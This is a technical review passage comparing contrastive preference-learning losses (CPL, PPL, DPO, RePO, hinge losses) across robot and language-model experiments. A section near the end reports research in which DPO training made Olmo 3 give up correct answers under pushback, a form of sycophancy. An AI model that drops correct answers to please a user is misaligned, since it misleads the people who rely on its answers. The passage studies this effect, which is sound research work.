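Cho and colleagues give an example with two states, s₁ and s₂. Data from a mediocre policy give s₂ a score of 10, which makes it look better than s₁, while data from the optimal policy give s₁ a score of 20, which reverses the preference. If each recording identifies its policy, the preferences don't contradict each other, because s₁ is better and the mediocre policy fails to exploit it. Without that information, a learner that treats all the data as optimal has to attribute the conflicting preferences to chance in the environment. They call this likelihood mismatch.

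The example is a problem for CPL only if raters judge a move by what the recorded agent would do next. If they judge by optimal advantage, the same moves in the same states get the same score whoever made them, so there is no conflict. The objection is therefore to CPL's model of raters rather than to its mathematics. It has some support from the study by Dandekar and colleagues, in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

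To turn the new definition into a loss, Cho and colleagues had to express Q^π_b through policies alone. Their policy deviation theorem does this in the maximum-entropy setting:

Q*(s, a) − Q^π_b(s, a) = α × average of Σ_{l≥1} γ^l KL(π_b(· | s_l) ‖ π*(· | s_l))

The average is over the trajectories that follow the action when π_b chooses every later move, and s_l is the state l moves after the action. The more the behaviour policy departs from the optimal policy after an action, the less that action is worth under the behaviour policy.

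The theorem follows from the same KL argument that links advantages to probabilities in CPL. In any state, using π_b instead of π* for one move lowers the value by α times the KL divergence between them. Summing these reductions over future moves, with discounting, gives the total loss in value. In the one-move gripper task with α = 1, the optimal policy has a value of 1.551, including the bonus for randomness, and the untrained policy has a value of 1.455. The difference of 0.097 equals the KL divergence of the untrained policy from the optimal one. With γ = 0.9, an earlier action that led to this state would be worth 0.087 less if the untrained policy chose the next move.

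The resulting method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), scores each move by its log-probability minus this future divergence. Computing the divergence exactly would require many simulated continuations, so Cho and colleagues estimate it from the next L moves of the recorded segment:

S = α Σ_t [ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + (1/L) Σ_{l=1..L} log (π_θ(a_{t+l} | s_{t+l}) / π_b(a_{t+l} | s_{t+l})) ]

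In practice, PPL is CPL without discounting, with more weight on later moves and an adjustment for how probable the recorded moves were under the policies that produced them. The adjustment only adds a constant to each pair's margin, because the behaviour policy is fixed. In the remaining terms, the first move's log-probability counts once, while that of a move at least L places into the segment counts twice.

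### Checking the special cases

Cho and colleagues say that both CPL and DPO follow from PPL, and they are right about CPL. If the behaviour policy is optimal, the divergence is zero and the score is the sum of optimal advantages. They state this condition only for preferred segments, but it must also hold for dispreferred segments, or the divergence for those segments stays in the loss. Dropping the look-ahead (L = 0 in their notation) also leaves the undiscounted CPL score.

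The claim about DPO does not hold. If the reference policy produced all the segments, then π_b = π_ref and the look-ahead term takes DPO's form. But the score also includes log π_θ(a_t | s_t), in which π_θ is not divided by the reference policy. For later moves the score is 2 log π_θ − log π_ref, which gives the reference policy half the relative weight it has in DPO.

When segments are one step long, there are no later steps to account for, so only the plain CPL term remains. PPL then matches DPO only if the reference policy is uniform.

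### CPL on new data

Cho and colleagues made new recordings for the same six MetaWorld tasks. Their homogeneous datasets come from policies that succeed about 50% of the time. Their heterogeneous datasets also include recordings from policies that succeed about 20% of the time. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks.

| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
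| Homogeneous, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Homogeneous, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Heterogeneous, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Heterogeneous, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

CPL did worse than plain imitation of the preferred segments in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The most extreme case was Bin Picking with dense heterogeneous data, where CPL succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 18.5% for imitation and 59.7% for PPL. PPL had the highest average on every dataset, but it beat P-IQL in only 14 of the 24 comparisons and always did worse on Door Open. PPL earned the highest return on that task but often failed to complete it, which Cho and colleagues attribute to a badly designed reward function.

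These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, apparently because the data differed. Hejna and colleagues' code cut recordings short after the arm had succeeded, so that successful moves would not dominate the segments. Cho and colleagues kept the full recordings. They also labeled segments using an expert that they had not retrained on the recorded attempts, which they acknowledge may have made the labels noisier. Their listed settings suggest that they used dropout, a common guard against overfitting, only when reproducing the original CPL results.

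Their reproducibility check supports this reading. They ran the official CPL code on the original datasets, then trained PPL on the same data.

| Original data | CPL as reported | CPL reproduced | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, average | 66.6 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| Sparse, average | 67.9 | 61.9 | 63.1 |
| Dense, Plate Slide only | 61.1 | 45.3 | 41.7 |
| Sparse, Plate Slide only | 56.4 | 41.1 | 42.9 |

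Most of CPL's original results were reproduced. The exception was Plate Slide, where the reproduced figures would put CPL below P-IQL in both datasets. On sparse Bin Picking, the reproduced runs varied so much that their average of 69% is not very informative. PPL performed about as well as CPL.

CPL can therefore work well with clean labels and trimmed recordings, and can fail without them. Imitation, P-IQL and PPL all performed better than CPL when trained on the same new data. Because Cho and colleagues changed the recordings and the labelling together, their experiments don't show which change hurt CPL's performance.

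It is also uncertain how much of PPL's advantage comes from knowing the behaviour policy. Cho and colleagues say they labelled segments as Hejna and colleagues did, by optimal advantage. If so, the artificial raters followed CPL's definition of regret rather than PPL's. They also tested a version of PPL that treats the behaviour policy as certain to choose each recorded action. This removes π_b from the score and leaves only the extra weight on later moves. On homogeneous data, this version did only slightly worse than full PPL, so most of PPL's lead over CPL there must come from something other than the policy labels. On heterogeneous data it did much worse than full PPL, which is better evidence that the labels help.

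Policy labels are easy to get when the agent collects its own data, since the program can record which policy is acting. In online tests on five tasks, PPL trained from scratch did about as well as PEBBLE, an established method with a reward model and a pretraining phase, using 8.8% as many parameters. Cho and colleagues found online training quite sensitive to which segments they chose to compare.

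### Adding safety labels

A single preference can mix up two things, how well the robot did the task and how safely it did it. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, separate them. Their method, PreSa, learns from comparisons of task performance together with a label for each segment, y = 1 for safe or y = −1 for unsafe. It minimises the KL-constrained CPL loss subject to a condition:

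average of σ( y × (segment's score − average score) ) ≥ δ

Segments are scored as in KL-constrained CPL. Safe segments should score above average and unsafe ones below. A safe segment that scores 3 above the average contributes 0.95 to the left-hand side, and an unsafe one with the same score contributes 0.05. During training, an adjustable weight on the condition grows while the policy violates it and shrinks otherwise.

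Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on simulated robots and cars that have to avoid hazards or keep to a speed limit. PreSa exceeded the permitted cost on 3 of the 17 tasks they show in detail, while a two-stage method that learns separate reward and cost models exceeded it on at least 12. Keeping the cost down also reduced the reward. On a group of four tasks with rolling balls and drones, PreSa averaged a normalised reward of 0.28, compared with 0.53 for the two-stage method. In the task where a ball has to run fast, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 1.94 to 0.09 and the reward from 0.35 to 0.19.

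The artificial raters in these tests preferred segments with more reward rather than those with less regret. Gong and colleagues justify this by saying that rewards and optimal advantages lead to the same best policy. That is true when either is used as the reward in training, but the two can still rank a pair of unfinished segments differently. PreSa's results therefore come from data that break CPL's assumption. They are mildly encouraging for the loss but are not evidence for the regret model.

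They also prove that, with enough data, the condition will hold about as well on new segments as on the training segments. They take this as assurance that a policy will remain safe when deployed. But the proof covers only new segments from the same source as the training segments, and a trained policy may visit states that the policies behind those segments never reached.

In a test with human feedback on simulated driving, evaluators judged 87% of PreSa's drives safe at an intersection and 83% in a U-turn, compared with 80% and 73% for CPL, which was trained on people's overall preferences. The evaluators saw the drives in random order without knowing which method produced them. Each method was judged on ten drives from each of three training runs, so the 7-point gap at the intersection is about two drives. PreSa also had safety labels that CPL did not.

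### Real robots

Recent preference training on real robots has mostly adapted DPO rather than CPL. Both methods need the log-probability of an action to compute their losses, but modern robot policies often have no simple formula for it. These policies start from random noise and turn it into a movement in small steps.

*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the log-ratio with a measure of how much better the trained network predicts the path from noise to the recorded movement than the reference network does. The researchers collect pairs from a two-armed robot at work. When the robot is about to fail, an operator rewinds it to an earlier state, restores the scene and demonstrates the right movement by remote control. The failed stretch becomes the dispreferred behaviour and the demonstration the preferred one. Both start in the same state, so the pairs avoid the unequal starting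 positions that affect CPL's random segments.

Wu and colleagues argue that contrasting whole trajectories gives too weak a signal about individual states, an objection that would apply to CPL as well. They construct a corrective movement for states along the failed stretch, so that the loss can compare two actions in each state. To stop both actions from becoming less probable, they add an imitation term and a penalty on the implicit reward r of each action:

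−½ [ log σ(r) + log σ(−r) ]

The penalty is lowest at r = 0, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.55 at r = 3 or −3. With this penalty and no imitation term, the implicit rewards of a pair settle at about 0.76 and −0.76 instead of moving apart indefinitely.

*Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) reports results for this loss after three rounds of corrections, with 100 attempts for each of three training runs. The robot succeeded 99% of the time at inserting bottles, 99% at putting a cap on a pen and 98% at plugging in a USB connector. Imitating only the corrections gave 93%, 88% and 86%. A method that used the same failures and corrections, but labelled them through an extra input to the policy, gave 95% on all three. Contrasting the operators' demonstrations with failures seems to help, though the demonstrations themselves clearly account for much of the success.

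*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) compared DPO and several of its relatives with ordinary fine-tuning for folding clothes. It used 60 demonstrations of the folding style a user wanted and 60 of a style the user did not want. Preference training matched the user's style better and needed fewer wanted demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning used only the wanted demonstrations, so part of the benefit may come from having more data.

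CPL assumes that preferences rank one behavior above another. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) study preferences without such a ranking. They point out that grasping a cup low is no better or worse than grasping it high, and that either is correct when someone asks for it. They therefore label demonstrations by style and train the robot to follow the requested style.

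## Experiments with language models

Papers that introduce a new preference loss usually report that it beats DPO, but these results are hard to interpret because DPO's settings can matter more than the choice of loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of β and learning rate. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination scored 295 Elo points above the worst, equivalent to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's improvement over the fine-tuned starting model was only 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below that starting model. A researcher who tunes a new loss carefully but leaves DPO on default settings could therefore find an advantage that comes from the tuning rather than the loss.

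Settings that worked well for one model size or dataset did not reliably work well for another. Choosing the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs also worked poorly, giving models that were, on average, halfway between the best and the worst or slightly below. Part of the problem is that β changes the scale of the loss, but even among runs with the same β, the loss did not consistently match model quality. CPL's convergence theorem assumes unlimited data, and with real data a lower loss is only weak evidence of a better model.

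### Eight losses with equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses by training the same fine-tuned model on the same preference pairs with each one. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss.

Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. These are DPO, IPO, SimPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which scores a response by log(π/(1 − π)). The other four are pointwise: they push the preferred response's score up and the dispreferred one's down separately. The simplest pointwise loss, ASFT, is

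−log σ(βr⁺) − log σ(−βr⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the two scores. With β = 1, scores of 1 and −1 give a loss of 0.63, while scores of 5 and 3 give 3.06. A pairwise logistic loss is 0.13 in both cases, because the gap is 2 each time.

The table shows win rates in percent for two of the tests. In the first, GPT-4o compared a 3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. In the second, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered the difficult prompts in the Arena-Hard benchmark.

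| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summaries, seven of the eight losses are within about two points of one another. On Arena-Hard, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so this would happen by chance 1.4% of the time. The same split appeared with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Differences among the pairwise losses are much less certain, because each Arena-Hard figure has a margin of error of nearly two points.

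Like plain CPL, SimPO and ORPO use no reference policy, and both did at least as well as DPO on Arena-Hard. This suggests that a well-tuned loss can work without a reference policy. But both methods average log-probabilities over a response's tokens, so their results don't test the plain sum that CPL uses.

Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses waste capacity that could go to harder pairs, because they may push both scores in a pair up or down together even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. Such shifts do not affect a pairwise loss. The same property allows preferred responses to lose probability during training, so it may have a benefit as well as a drawback. The explanation remains a hypothesis, though it fits the absence of a clear difference on the easy summarisation task.

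The tuning also removed one claimed advantage of ORPO, which its inventors designed to combine imitation and preference training in a single stage. In that form, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.8%. With imitation as a separate first stage, the rate was 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. The first stage can be short, since all the losses reached at least 95% of their full score with only 5–10% of the imitation data, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations.

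### Which differences survive

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 losses on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Li trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters five times with each loss. Models trained with DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average. CPO, whose contrastive term is one-step CPL, reached 51.4%, and a hinge loss reached 49.9%. SimPO, at 38.2%, was the only loss that differed significantly from DPO.

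Several limitations weaken Li's evidence that the losses perform equally well. Li used default settings instead of tuning each loss. For 12 of the losses, training ended at exactly the same loss value in all five runs because a software bug kept the data in the same order. ORPO was 4.1 points better than DPO, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed differences of a few points.

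The ranking also changed with scale. In a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored highest of the five methods tested, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 75.8% for the untrained model. Some of its lead came from putting answers in the automatic marker's format. On MATH, a harder set of problems, five methods at the 1.5-billion scale finished within 0.54 points of one another. The best loss for one task and model may well not be the best for others.

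Generating new answers during training made a larger difference at the small scale. A version of GRPO with four samples per problem solved 58.0% of GSM8K problems, 8.9 points more than DPO in runs where Li had fixed the bug. Li sees this as partly contradicting the equivalence between GRPO and DPO that Wu, Ma and colleagues described, but that equivalence concerns the update from a given pair of answers. Here DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO kept sampling new answers.

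### DPO in a published recipe

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI trained first by imitation, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The DPO stage divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores after each stage.

| Test | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
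|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

DPO improved the model at mathematics, programming and chat but made it worse at following exact instructions. Reinforcement learning then raised instruction following above its level before DPO. It also improved the model more when applied after DPO than directly after imitation, so contrastive training in this recipe prepares the model for reinforcement learning. A later open recipe, *Rufus-Air* (2026), uses imitation to build broad abilities and several stages of reinforcement learning to refine them, starting with the tasks whose rewards are most reliable.

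### Adding the behaviour policy to DPO

Regret-based preference optimization (RePO), from *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, brings the idea behind PPL to language models. It adds a term to DPO's score for the policy that produced the data. Token t in a response of T tokens scores

α [ log (π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)) + (1/(T−t)) Σ_{l=1..T−t} log (π_θ(a_{t+l} | s_{t+l}) / π_b(a_{t+l} | s_{t+l})) ]

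The first part of RePO is the DPO score. The second part uses the policy deviation theorem to estimate how much worse the rest of the response was because the behaviour policy π_b was not optimal. Removing the second part turns RePO into DPO, but PPL does not reduce to DPO in this way.

As in PPL, knowing π_b only adds a constant to each pair's margin, so training differs from DPO in the weight on each token. The first token's log-probability appears only in its own score, while a later token's also appears in the scores of all the tokens before it. In the sum of the scores for a 100-token response, the last token has about 6.2 times the weight of the first. The average weight is about 2, compared with 1 in DPO, so the same temperature does not give the same strength of training.

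The researchers trained Qwen3 models on about 16,000 chat pairs written by four other Qwen models, and separately on about 69,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. They also tested a simpler version that assumes the behaviour policy was certain to choose each recorded token, which removes π_b from the score. It does not need the original model's probabilities, so they used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on solutions from a Qwen model. KTO, one of the baselines, learns from single responses labelled good or bad. All figures in the table are percentages.

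| Loss | Arena-Hard, Qwen 1.7B | Arena-Hard, Qwen 4B | GSM8K, Qwen 4B | MATH, Qwen 4B | GSM8K, Llama 8B | MATH, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.4 | 25.4 | 78.8 | 61.2 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| DPO | 23.4 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 56.7 | 44.5 | 13.5 |
| IPO | 21.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 | 58.4 | 45.8 | 13.4 |
| KTO | 30.4 | 63.9 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 19.5 |
| RePO | 27.1 | 60.1 | 90.6 | 65.5 | not tested | not tested |
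| RePO without π_b | 26.6 | 59.9 | 91.1 | 65.7 | 62.2 | 21.3 |

Both versions of RePO beat DPO and IPO in every reported comparison, often by a wide margin. KTO is much more competitive with RePO and beats it on Arena-Hard at both model sizes. With the 4-billion-parameter model, KTO also wins on MATH and leads on a set of competition problems by 55.0% to 42.5%. RePO has the higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at both sizes. KTO's strong results are also a reason to be cautious about the advantage Gorbatovski and colleagues found for pairwise losses, since KTO does not need pairs and was not among the eight losses they compared.

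Removing π_b made little difference. As with PPL on homogeneous robot data, most of the improvement may therefore come from the extra weight on later tokens. One model wrote every solution in the mathematics data, so there was no mixture of behaviour policies to correct for.

When training started from the version of Llama already trained to follow instructions, RePO without π_b raised the MATH score from 42.2% to 46.5% but lowered the GSM8K score from 82.0% to 80.4%. DPO lowered the MATH score to 34.6% and the GSM8K score to 77.6%.

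The paper cites CPL but does not include it as a baseline. Its DPO results cover one variant, undiscounted KL-constrained CPL with tokens as actions, but it does not test plain CPL or discounted CPL. The size of RePO's lead over DPO is also uncertain, because the paper reports DPO's MATH score with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as 56.7% in one place and 63.7% in another. The lead is therefore either 8.9 points or 1.8.

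### The masked-solution test

The researchers also asked whether RePO favours complete solutions without being shown that they are better. They cut the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, from correct solutions and paired each original with its shortened version, which they labelled as dispreferred. They added up to 30,000 of these pairs to the training data.

DPO's GSM8K score rose from 72.6% to 77.7% with the smaller Qwen model and from 85.2% to 88.6% with the larger one. RePO's score changed little, from 80.5% to 80.3% with the smaller model and from 90.6% to 91.0% with the larger one, and remained higher than DPO's. The paper concludes that RePO has this preference built in, whereas DPO has to learn it from data.

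The result fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. RePO puts the most weight on the end of a solution, where the answer is, so it may learn from ordinary pairs much of what DPO learns from the masked ones. Its higher starting score also leaves less room for improvement.

The test also doesn't show that people judge by regret. A correct solution and a shortened copy of it both contain no mistakes, so both have zero regret, and the ordinary version of the regret model that CPL assumes predicts no preference between them. The partial-return model predicts the labels the researchers used, because only the complete solution earns the reward for a right answer. RePO's definition of regret also predicts these labels, since the behaviour policy might have failed to finish the solution.

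### What the bad example adds

Comparisons contain bad examples as well as good ones, but a model can also learn by imitating the good ones alone. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, ask when adding the failures helps. In their setting, a base policy π₀ produces responses that succeed or fail, and response a has a success rate Q(a). Training a flexible policy to imitate the successes gives

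π(a) ∝ π₀(a) Q(a)

Responses that succeed more often therefore become more probable. Sarangi and Sinha compare this with SLiC's hinge loss on pairs of one successful and one failed response. The contrastive term is max(0, δ − d) without a reference and max(0, δ − ρ) with π₀ as the reference, where d is the raw log-probability gap, ρ is the gap relative to the reference, and δ is the target margin. Both versions also include a term, weighted by λ, that trains the model to imitate the successful response.

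Suppose there are two responses, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.5 and base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. When a success and a failure come from different responses, the success comes from the better response 80% of the time. With λ = 0, these pairs widen the gap in favour of the better response until the gap reaches δ, where their loss is zero. The other 20% keep narrowing the gap, so it settles at δ. The table compares the resulting policies with those from one-step CPL and DPO trained on the same pairs.

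| Training | Probability of better response | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| Imitating successes | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| Hinge, no reference, δ = 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.665 |
| Hinge, with reference, δ = 0.2 | 0.647 | 0.694 |
| Hinge, no reference, δ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| Hinge, with reference, δ = 1 | 0.803 | 0.741 |
| One-step CPL, α = 1 | 0.800 | 0.740 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.857 | 0.757 |

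Training with a margin of δ = 0.2 and no reference makes the policy worse, because the loss reduces the base policy's log-probability gap from log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to 0.2. Using a reference adds the margin to the existing gap, so the policy improves. It still does worse than imitation unless δ exceeds log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, the amount by which imitation widens the gap.

DPO does better because it uses how often each response wins, not just which one wins more often. Among pairs that contrast responses 1 and 2, the odds that response 1 is the success are

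Q₁(1 − Q₂) / (Q₂(1 − Q₁))

This fits the Bradley–Terry model with scores of log(Q/(1 − Q)), so with β = 1 the ideal DPO policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) Q(a) / (1 − Q(a))

Imitation gives the same formula without the division by 1 − Q, the failure rate. The bad examples contribute this division, which favours responses that seldom fail. With β = 1, the ideal DPO policy therefore never does worse than imitation in a one-step problem. A larger β weakens the effect, and in this example DPO does worse than imitation once β exceeds about 3.

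### When contrast is guaranteed to help

Sarangi and Sinha prove several general results about the hinge losses:

- With a reference, the trained policy is never worse than the base policy, whatever the values of δ and λ. This holds even for tasks with many steps.
- In one-step problems, both losses do at least as well as imitation if δ and λ are large enough. They do strictly better unless all the responses that ever succeed have the same success rate.
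- If the base policy gives better responses higher probabilities, the loss with a reference does at least as well as the one without. If it gives them lower probabilities, the order is reversed.

In the example, the reversal would occur if the base probabilities were 0.4 for the better response and 0.6 for the worse one. A margin of 1 would then give a success rate of 0.719 without a reference and 0.693 with one, because a reference policy carries over the base policy's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

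If each response either always succeeds or always fails, as on a mathematics problem with an automatic marker, imitating the successes is already perfect. When contrastive training still beats imitation on such problems, the cause must be limited data, imperfect optimisation or the way a network shares parameters between prompts. The theory covers none of these, because it assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent anything.

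The experiments tested the losses on a search system in which a language model finds passages by generating short identifiers for them. The collection had 8.84 million passages, and another model scored each passage's relevance. Training with the losses started from three checkpoints from the search model's original training. The first two columns of the table give the average reward of identifiers sampled from the model, and the last column gives the average reward of the results that beam search returned.

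| Training | Sampled, early start | Sampled, final start | Beam search, middle start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.631 | 0.438 |
| Imitating successes | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.417 |
| DPO | 0.490 | 0.651 | 0.474 |
| SimPO | 0.358 | 0.620 | 0.474 |
| DPO with imitation | 0.527 | 0.657 | 0.474 |
| Hinge with imitation, no reference | 0.683 | 0.720 | 0.476 |
| Hinge with imitation and reference | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.486 |

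Imitation improved the samples but made the search results worse. From the early start, DPO produced worse samples than no training, but from the middle start it improved the search results. This would make sense if DPO ranked the identifiers in its training pairs well while moving probability to poor ones outside them, but the experiment did not measure where the probability went. The hinge losses did well on both samples and search results.

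The comparison with imitation somewhat favours the hinge losses, because the researchers chose the best of 45 combinations of margin and imitation weight for each, while imitation had neither setting to tune. Using a reference policy improved the score on samples by only 0.001 from the early starting model, 0.004 from the middle one and 0.002 from the final one, with standard errors of about 0.001 on each score. In theory, a reference should help more as the starting model improves, but these differences are too small and uneven to confirm that.

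### Contrast can transfer unwanted traits

The good and bad examples in a dataset may differ in ways that nobody intended. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found such a case in Olmo 3. (The title refers to contrastive losses in general, not to the translation method CPO.) The researchers asked models factual questions, then challenged the correct answers with replies such as "That's wrong!" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before the DPO stage and 32% of the time after it.

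About half of the DPO pairs consist of a response from a large Qwen model, assumed to be better, and one from a small Qwen model. The large model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. When one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the dispreferred ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. DPO therefore pushes the trained model towards whatever distinguishes the first model from the second, which here includes the large model's greater tendency to give in.

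Swapping the labels is the most convincing test. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and reversing the labels on the same pairs lowered the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of the teachers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the models' rates.

Imitating only the preferred responses produced less than half of DPO's increase. Six other losses, including IPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, so changing the loss would not have prevented the problem. Changing the data might have, because training only on the other half of Olmo's pairs gave a much smaller increase. Those responses came from a varied pool of models, and GPT-4.1 chose the better one in each pair.

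### Conversations and agents

Hejna and colleagues proposed multi-turn conversation as a natural use for CPL, but only 10,000 of Olmo's 260,000 training pairs (4%) had more than one turn. The sycophancy nevertheless appeared in the second turn of a conversation. Training on single replies can evidently change how a model behaves later in a conversation, even when the data contain no example of that behaviour.

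Contrasting individual steps is harder to justify than contrasting single replies, because an action's success rate depends on what the policy does next, which training also changes. Sarangi and Sinha construct a task with several steps in which their hinge losses do worse than imitation for every margin and every finite imitation weight. In a second task, the loss without a reference performs better even though the base policy favours the better action at every step.

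Suppose an agent is equally likely to answer a question from memory or to run a web search. Its memory is right 50% of the time. After a search, the untrained agent reads the results correctly 40% of the time. Its overall success rate is 45%, and memory looks like the better choice. Now suppose training also teaches the agent to read search results perfectly, which makes searching the better choice.

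Imitating the successes lowers the probability of searching from 50% to 44%, because the successes come from the period when searches often failed. The trained agent reads perfectly and succeeds 72% of the time. A hinge loss with a margin of 1 and a small imitation term also teaches perfect reading, but it strengthens the outdated bias against searching more than imitation alone does. It lowers the probability of searching to 27%, so the agent succeeds only 63% of the time.

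CPL would avoid this mistake if its labels followed the regret model. Optimal advantages score each step as if the agent will act as well as possible afterward, so searching would score higher from the start than answering from memory. But records of success and failure do not provide such labels, which would have to come from raters who could predict how well the trained agent will read search results.
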